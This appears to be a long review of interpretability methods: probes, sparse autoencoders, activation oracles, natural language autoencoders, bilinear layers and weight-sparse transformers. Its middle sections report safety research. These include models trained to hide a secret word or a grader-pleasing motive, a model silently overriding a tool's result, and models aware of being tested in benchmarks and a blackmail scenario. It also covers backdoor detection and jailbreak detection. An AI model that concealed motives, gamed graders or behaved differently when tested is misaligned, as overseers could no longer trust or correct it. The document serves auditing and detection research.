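A tool might still be worth using if it helps with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this and reported mostly negative results. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

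A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected these detectors to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector made from a few meaningful parts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Further training of the sparse autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the reconstructions had probably lost some of the relevant information.

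*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion about probing under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or unreliable labels. Detectors based on sparse autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones and warned that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

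Smith and colleagues decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though they didn't call the method useless. It had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as closing brackets, which a detector could have used to tell them apart.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the probing test didn't measure what it was supposed to. Even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not produce better detectors, so the problem could be with interpretability in general or with the choice of task. Another commenter pointed out that the linear probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of the concept the researchers cared about. The model's own concept might differ slightly from "harmful intent", in which case a sparse autoencoder that found it correctly would still do worse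 than the probe. One of the team answered that the decision also rested on several other failures, and that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

A linear probe is a better choice than a sparse autoencoder for someone who knows what to look for and has examples of it. But a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of, and the probing test provides little evidence about how well sparse autoencoders do that.

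Later work has mostly used these dictionaries for exploration. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the negative results. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in debugging strange behaviour and studying large circuits than in new sparse autoencoder designs. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, and a public library supports small open-weight models.

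Large tools can produce an impractical amount of output, since a long conversation can activate millions of entries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations averaged over each message. In a test conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest entries in an ordinary sparse autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged entries as a description of a message 77% of the time. The averaged entries were worse for picking the right message out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary entries, because ordinary entries often correspond to particular words. These preliminary results show that a coarser tool can sometimes give a more useful answer.

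### Asking a language model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Usually both start as copies of the same model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations early in the oracle's processing, next to a question in plain English, such as whether the text expressed a positive opinion. They trained the oracle on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words just before or after the activations.

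They then tested the oracle on 20 models that each gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It had trained only on the original model, and the word wasn't in the prompt, so its correct answers probably came from the activations rather than from the oracle itself. In another group of models, which followed secret coded instructions, the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

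Simple prompting still matched or beat the oracle in some tests. The oracle gives no reasons for its answers and tends to answer even when it has little information.

### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher's question can also reveal the expected answer. The tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this because it doesn't need a question. It has two parts, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations for a single token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activations. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activations, in some form.

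The verbaliser is a full copy of the model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Together they have roughly one and two-thirds times as many parameters as the model they explain.

Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original list of activations, V(h) is the verbaliser's text, and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

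FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training begins with imitation, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text excerpts and describes what a language model might be "thinking" about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. At this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

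Both parts then train to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions. A penalty keeps its writing from changing too much during training. By the end, the reconstructions explain between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations.

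This process does not directly reward text for being true or readable. Without the imitation stage, some early runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The imitation stage also makes plausible explanations weak evidence that the method works, because a verbaliser that learned its style from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking is likely to sound plausible anyway.

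### Is the text true?

The two parts might have developed a code that carries information in the choice or order of words rather than in their meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly. Summarising an explanation in two or three sentences lowered it more, but summarising also removes ordinary content. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

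Another experiment used the text to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line was about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Some of the other results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

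This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the word more likely in any context. A second experiment partly answers this objection. A prompt asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't name any number. A random change to the activations had less effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

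The most practical test was an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this motive. An AI auditor had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and under 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. It also didn't help when auditors could search the part of the training data that described the grader's biases, because a simple search already worked well.

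The verbaliser in this game began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of those biases. It may have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading everything from the activations. That possibility doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to expose the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Many of the explanations contain false statements about the text the model was reading, which is the clearest evidence against them. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

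The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the topic worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. One reason training doesn't remove such errors may be that they still help reconstruction. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor produce activations about Korean history.

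Anyone can catch these errors by checking the prompt, but nobody can check a claim that the model secretly suspects something in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is itself a black box. Nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a particular statement, and the verbaliser might "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". A powerful probe presents the same difficulty, but a verbaliser can do far more reasoning of its own.

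Some critics think work of this kind is caught between explaining how a model works and improving practical results. Working with a model's internals takes extra resources, yet researchers judge the work by its practical results, and methods that ignore the internals often do as well with fewer. Projects then survive if they improve the chosen measure, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. On this view, natural language autoencoders may fail by both standards, because they don't reveal a mechanism and can invent the thoughts that a safety team is looking for.

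The criticism is mostly right about mechanisms, because the text describes what the activations might represent, not how the model computes with them. But the criticism is too pessimistic about practical value. When training data is unavailable, the auditing result is a real improvement over those of the other interpretability tools, though the critics are right that this improvement shouldn't count as an explanation of the model.

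### Which uses tolerate an opaque tool?

An opaque tool does the least harm when people use it only for ideas they can check in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The natural language explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language, often before the message gave any reason to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. That discovery doesn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful, because the researchers could read the data themselves.

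When there is no such record to check, a different kind of tool can help. In one test, a rigged program returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the program. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the model's early answer influenced the output more than the program's result did. Both tools could be wrong, but they are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

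Comparisons between groups can also tolerate some errors if they are about equally common in each group. Anthropic reports that 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark produced explanations suggesting that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check this measure, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as the model's actual degree of suspicion.

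The compute required limits these uses too. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Continuous monitoring needs a method that uses much less compute, such as a linear probe, which researchers can test on labelled examples.

None of these tools can prove that a model has no hidden problems. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the explanations indicated awareness of being tested less often than Claude's own written reasoning did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. In the auditing game, explanations from a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the automated grader, and even auditors with the more successful version missed the hidden motive at least 85% of the time.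 Researchers would need to plant known problems in test models and measure how often a tool misses them before taking a lack of findings as reassurance.

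## Would replacing ReLU make networks easier to analyse?

Replacing ReLU with GELU or softplus smooths out the kink but leaves most of the mathematics unchanged. A more radical replacement removes the activation function and gets its non-linearity from multiplication. The network then computes a polynomial, which can be analysed with exact algebraic methods that don't work on functions with kinks. Another proposal replaces neural networks with models that train to the same result every time.

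### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer computes two lists of weighted sums from its input x and multiplies them entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Another table of weights combines the products into outputs. This layer is SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current language models, without its smooth activation function.

Multiplying out the brackets turns each output into a sum with one term for every pair of inputs:

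xᵀBx = the sum of Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j

B is a square table, and Bᵢⱼ is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of Bᵢⱼ and Bⱼᵢ affects the output, so researchers set each to half that sum, which makes B symmetric.

The ReLU network for exclusive-or needed two neurons and had three linear regions. A bilinear layer needs one neuron, with weights of 1 and −1 in both W and V, and one formula:

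(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

B = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

The output is 0 if the inputs match and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

A symmetric table has eigenvectors, directions at right angles to one another that split the output into separate squares:

xᵀBx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvalue λ is the strength of one direction v. For exclusive-or, the direction (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 2 and (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0, so the layer responds to the difference between its inputs and ignores their sum. A program can work this out from the weights alone, and it's true for every input.

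B also removes an ambiguity that makes ReLU neurons hard to read. Two neurons that compute x₁(x₁ − 2x₂) and x₂ · x₂ add up to the same exclusive-or function as the single neuron above, although neither resembles it. The symmetric B is identical for the one-neuron and two-neuron versions. In general, two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric B tables match.

Eigenvectors aren't always the clearest description, however. Consider x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and its eigenvectors give

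x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

This is correct, but "multiply the two inputs" is much easier to understand.

### Reading a layer from its weights

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with a single bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They computed B for each possible answer and displayed its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, two of the strongest eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly matched strokes that a 5 doesn't have. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

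When Pearce and colleagues trained the model without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. They used those pixels to design patterns that made the model misclassify digits, which is good evidence that the model relied on those pixels. When they added noise to the training images, the eigenvectors looked much more like digits. The decomposition is exact either way, so part of the readability came from the training rather than from the bilinear layer.

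In a deeper model, a researcher first has to find which outputs of a middle layer are meaningful. Pearce and colleagues did this by training sparse autoencoders, so their analysis no longer relied on the weights alone. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one dictionary entry promoted words such as "good" after a negation. The layer computed it mainly by multiplying features for negation by features for negative words, so both had to be present. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, as in the formula for x₁x₂. Their eigenvectors alone predicted the entry's strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the entry was active.

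Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also checked many entries in models of 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most of these entries, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 when the entry was active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

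Bilinear layers probably don't prevent superposition, because they can filter out small errors, as ReLU can. Squaring reduces interference of 0.03 to 0.0009 and leaves a signal of 1 unchanged. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may have several meanings. Each eigenvector also responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, because the formula squares v·x, the dot product of the eigenvector and the input.

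### Stacking the layers

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so L layers produce terms with up to 2^L inputs multiplied together. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues trained a three-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers. Its first layer received 256 numbers. A general polynomial of degree eight in 256 variables has about 500 trillion coefficients, so writing out the exact formula would be as useless as listing a ReLU network's linear regions.

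They instead treated the model as a tensor network, a large table of coefficients stored as a set of small connected tables. Their algorithm keeps the directions at each layer that matter most to the whole model and discards the rest, which removed about 70% of the dimensions without lowering accuracy. A standard method that looks at one layer at a time gave an estimate of 83 to 229 important dimensions in the connections between layers. Taking the whole model into account reduced the estimate to 2 to 13.

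The first two layers did little multiplication of one input by another. Each layer also receives a constant input of 1, and multiplying an input by 1 leaves it unchanged. Terms that do this made up about 90% of the first two layers' weights, measured by overall size. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image almost as if the earlier layers were linear, and the results looked like digits. The clothing classifier of Chu and colleagues was also readable because it was nearly linear. A fully linear model couldn't replace the house-number model, because it gets only 23% of the images right.

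Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, because more complex interactions could develop across layers. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) makes a broader case for tensor networks, but its experiments were also small, on the scale of classifying handwritten digits.

### What it costs

In Dooms and colleagues' results, ReLU networks are slightly more accurate than theirs, by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth from one to four layers, although they write in the abstract that the two are equally accurate.

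The gap seems smaller for language. Pearce and colleagues compared small language models built with three kinds of layer by their error in predicting the next token.

| Layer | Error after the same amount of data | Error after the same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| Gated, with ReLU as the curve | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models of about 500 million parameters and replaced both SwiGLU and the attention layers with polynomial versions. The model with both replacements needed about 4% more data to reach the same error, and nearly all of that increase came from replacing attention. Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. Smaller models did much worse with the replacements, perhaps because Riggs used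 settings that others had tuned for standard attention at that size.

According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a practical obstacle is that deployed models still use gated layers, so getting a bilinear model means training a new one from scratch. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that training from scratch may not be necessary. They took TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually made the activation function in its gated layers linear as they continued training. After 400 million tokens, its error was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with the original activation function, and the gap was still shrinking. They didn't change the attention layers, so the converted model as a whole wasn't a polynomial.

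### Comparing two networks exactly

A researcher may want to know whether two networks compute the same function, for example to check that a simplified copy is faithful. Testing them on data can miss differences. The functions (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁² + x₂² agree whenever either input is 0, so data in which the inputs are never both nonzero can't distinguish them, but at (1, 1) the outputs are 0 and 2.

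Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a measure that doesn't depend on test data:

similarity = average of f(x)g(x) / √(average of f(x)² × average of g(x)²)

The averages cover all possible inputs, weighted by a standard normal distribution. For polynomial networks, a program can calculate them exactly from the weights, layer by layer. The similarity is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. For the two functions above, it is 8/√(12 × 8), or about 0.82, so the measure detects the difference.

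They tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They trained a model on house numbers, then stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the training images and labelled those images "9". The model learned to label 96% of stamped images "9", but its accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal this. The table shows how clearly each method separated copies of the model saved before the backdoor from those saved after it.

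| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Comparing outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Comparing the weights one by one | 0.15 |
| The new measure | 0.24 |
| The new measure, for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Comparing outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The new measure beat every method that didn't require knowing the trigger. But it needs a clean copy for comparison, which an auditor may not have. It also showed that something about "9" had changed but did not identify the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated detection better than attribution. The measure also relies on random inputs drawn from a normal distribution, which look like static, so it counts differences on images that nobody would use.

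In a two-layer language model, the measure also showed sharp changes during training that other measures blurred. It can show when the model changed but doesn't identify what the model learned.

Some ReLU networks can also be compared this way. In 2009, Cho and Saul published a formula for the average product of two ReLU neurons' outputs over normally distributed inputs, which allows an exact comparison of networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The formula isn't exact for deeper ReLU networks, whereas the polynomial method works on deeper models.

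### Which exact questions become easy?

Replacing ReLU with a bilinear layer makes it easier to find the largest output a layer can produce across all inputs of length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. For a bilinear layer, this maximum is the largest eigenvalue of B, which a program can find quickly. For exclusive-or, the maximum is 2, reached at about (0.71, −0.71). For ReLU networks, finding the maximum is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

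The advantage disappears if the inputs are yes/no values. One NP-hard problem is to paint each junction in a museum red or blue so that as many corridors as possible join different colours. With red as 0 and blue as 1, the exclusive-or (xᵢ − xⱼ)² is 1 for each corridor that joins different colours and 0 for the rest. A bilinear layer can add this up over all the corridors, so finding the layer's largest output solves the painting problem.

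A second layer makes analysis difficult even for input vectors of length 1. Let each entry of the vector stand for a person. The first layer squares the entries, and the second multiplies the squares for each pair of people who know each other and adds up the products. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the largest possible output is (1 − 1/k)/2, where k is the size of the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. Finding k is NP-hard, so finding the largest output is too.

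### Models that train to the same result

Separate training runs can produce different models even with bilinear layers, which give a unique description of each trained model. The strongest eigenvectors in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers were similar but not identical across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which looks for polynomial features in the activations of language models, reports that the overall space is stable but the individual features within it vary.

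In *Joseph Van Name's Shortform*, Van Name wants to eliminate this variation. He calls a model pseudodeterministic if its training score has only one local optimum, a point that no small change can improve. Training then reaches the same model from any starting point. In practice, he allows for tiny rounding errors and harmless differences such as rescaling.

His main example is the LSRDR, short for L₂,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction. It replaces a list of n-by-n tables A₁, …, Aᵣ with smaller d-by-d tables X₁, …, Xᵣ that maximise

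ρ(A₁⊗X₁ + … + Aᵣ⊗Xᵣ) / √ρ(X₁⊗X₁ + … + Xᵣ⊗Xᵣ)

A⊗X is the matrix you get by replacing each entry of A with that entry times X. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. Dividing by the second quantity prevents the score from rising just because the X matrices are scaled up.

With d = 1, each X is a single number. Suppose A₁ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, A₂ has 4 and 2, and every other entry is 0. The score is then the larger of |3x₁ + 4x₂| and |x₁ + 2x₂|, divided by √(x₁² + x₂²). Its only peak, apart from rescaling, is at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, where the score is 5. The reduction keeps the first diagonal entry of each table and discards the second.

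A unique optimum isn't guaranteed. If A₁ has 2 and 0 on its diagonal and A₂ has 0 and 1, the score is the larger of 2|x₁| and |x₂|, divided by the same square root. It has one peak at (1, 0), with a score of 2, and another at (0, 1), with a score of 1. Training that starts close to the lower peak stays there. Van Name's evidence that his models usually avoid this problem comes from training a model repeatedly from random starting points. If the results always match, he presumes that there is only one optimum, though he says he has no proof. For one of his classifiers, he had to add a penalty to the score before the results matched.

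Van Name developed LSRDRs to evaluate the security of block ciphers, a common type of encryption. He has since used related models to represent words and classify data.

### Does a unique solution help people understand a model?

Van Name argues that a pseudodeterministic model contains no random information left over from its starting weights and that it inherits the symmetries of its training data. For example, suppose every training picture also appears in mirror image with the same label. If mirroring a model's weights never changes its score, the mirror image of the best model is also a best model, so if there is only one, it must be its own mirror image. He also argues that it is easier to prove theorems about a problem with a unique solution.

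Linear regression with a standard penalty on large weights has these advantages too, but with a million inputs it has a million weights, too many for anyone to take in. Uniqueness removes one source of confusion, but it doesn't make the model small or give its parts a clear meaning.

It's also unclear how much the random starting weights complicate the analysis of ordinary networks. Van Name trained two networks on the same random data and found that, by his measure, their internal activations were less similar than random vectors. He concluded that neural networks are too messy to understand well, but random data gave these networks no general pattern to learn. On tasks with a clear structure, separate runs often have much more in common, as with the digit eigenvectors and the waves in modular addition. Researchers can also train a network several times and focus on what the runs share.

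Van Name has shown that some of his models have a tidy mathematical description. In one case, he started from a quantum operation that scrambles one randomly chosen qubit out of six (qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer). In the trained model, the number of times each eigenvalue occurred was a binomial coefficient, such as 6, 15 or 20. He hasn't proved that this pattern always occurs. The input was also a neat mathematical object, so the result gives little reason to expect a model trained on photographs or text to have an equally neat description.

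The method also doesn't yet cover the models people most want to understand. Van Name reports pseudodeterministic models with several layers, but none that correspond to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, or to transformers. He says uniqueness is harder to get when each update uses a small random batch of data, so training might have to use the whole dataset for every update. That would be impractical for a language model, which usually goes through its training text only a few times.

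He considers interpretability worth a loss in performance. He also says that one can find the global optimum only when the objective is easy enough, so he regards such models as interpretable rather than high-performing. This weakens the case that uniqueness makes a model readable, since an easy task may produce a model that is both unique and simple.

Exact algebra also doesn't show what an eigenvector represents. Like the labelled nodes in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an eigenvector still has to be connected with something in the world. This was easy for digits, because a person could look at the eigenvector as a picture. In a language model, an eigenvector is a list of hundreds of numbers, and Pearce and colleagues needed sparse autoencoders to interpret it. One advocate of polynomial language models, who had been trying to reverse-engineer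 them, said in 2026 that this was still very hard, and not yet possible even for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

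## Can a network be trained to be readable, and what does that cost?

Engineers can also leave the activation function alone and limit the connections between neurons. In an ordinary network, a neuron receives every number that reaches its layer, so tracing one step of a calculation can mean following thousands of weights. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with almost all weights set to zero. On simple tasks, these models had circuits about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. A later study also found that the method for extracting their circuits can give misleading results.

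### Training with most weights at zero

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code that other OpenAI models had written. Each training step first adjusts every weight slightly, as usual. The program then keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half the weights in a table of 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would leave 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight that has been set to zero can come back if a later adjustment makes it large enough to be kept.

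The share of nonzero weights falls gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues can widen a model without adding nonzero weights, which gives it more neurons with fewer connections each. They hoped this would make the model less likely to mix several concepts in one neuron or spread one concept over many.

Sparse autoencoders use activation sparsity, which Leo Gao distinguishes from circuit sparsity in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, while circuit sparsity means most features have no connection to most others. Setting weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the model's own neurons and channels as its features. It also rules out the stray connections that overlapping features create in ordinary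 models. Gao considers having to train a new model a downside, but the team accepted it because the method made the circuits so clean.

### Finding and measuring the circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

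To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node an on/off switch. A node can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Switching a node off holds it at its average value over the training text. A second round of training then adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target is a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

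A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges. The sixteenfold difference is an average over the tasks. Switching off only the small circuits severely damaged the model's performance, which shows that they were also necessary.

Keeping fewer weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

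These models use GELU, as GPT-2 did, so their readability didn't come from replacing ReLU or returning to it. They are also unusual in keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer. Gao and colleagues found that a little of this helped, but too much made the trade-off worse.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind should close the string.

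A later attention head copies this record to the end of the string. An attention head compares a number from the current token, called the query, with a number from each earlier token, called the key, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the detector supplies the key, and the head copies the record of the type.

Suppose the match is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for four other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the head's attention. If the type is 1 for double and −1 for single, the head outputs roughly 0.97 or −0.97, and the sign determines which closing mark the model writes.

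Gao and colleagues tested details of this account, including their claim that the query is effectively constant. Fixing the query at one value throughout the training text raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did.

This circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between the four main components and the rest of the network. Some of the nodes have the same single meaning throughout the training text, but others don't. A complete explanation of how the network does this task therefore doesn't fully explain the neurons involved.

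### A prediction about long lists

In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 with one opening bracket and 0.2 with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the list with two brackets has 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model would be expected to misclassify it as a simple list.

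Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.

This is probably the paper's best evidence that a readable circuit can be useful. The circuit suggested a specific mistake, which anyone can check for by running the model, without trusting the switches or the diagram. The result for dense models also suggests that the method isn't unique to sparsely trained models, although a dense model could fail on long lists for a different reason.

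Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Even so, the bracket circuit was much more entangled than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They describe the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, as only partially interpretable. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value, then uses the name to look up that place later.

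When leogao (2025) announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would extend to larger circuits, such as those behind a model's high-level goals and principles. The paper gives no firm answer. According to the paper, complex behaviour in capable models will probably produce extremely large circuits even if all goes well, people may need AI systems to understand them, and some behaviour may have no simple description.

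### When pruning invents a circuit

Small circuits are only useful if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and by a smaller margin.

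Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the model would normally write "she". Drori changed the required word to "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find, but a reliable method shouldn't have found one at all. By choosing which nodes to switch off, the method can create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

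Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and 81% of those with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that relied on the second name and failed when the genders matched.

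Individual nodes could change their meaning too. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

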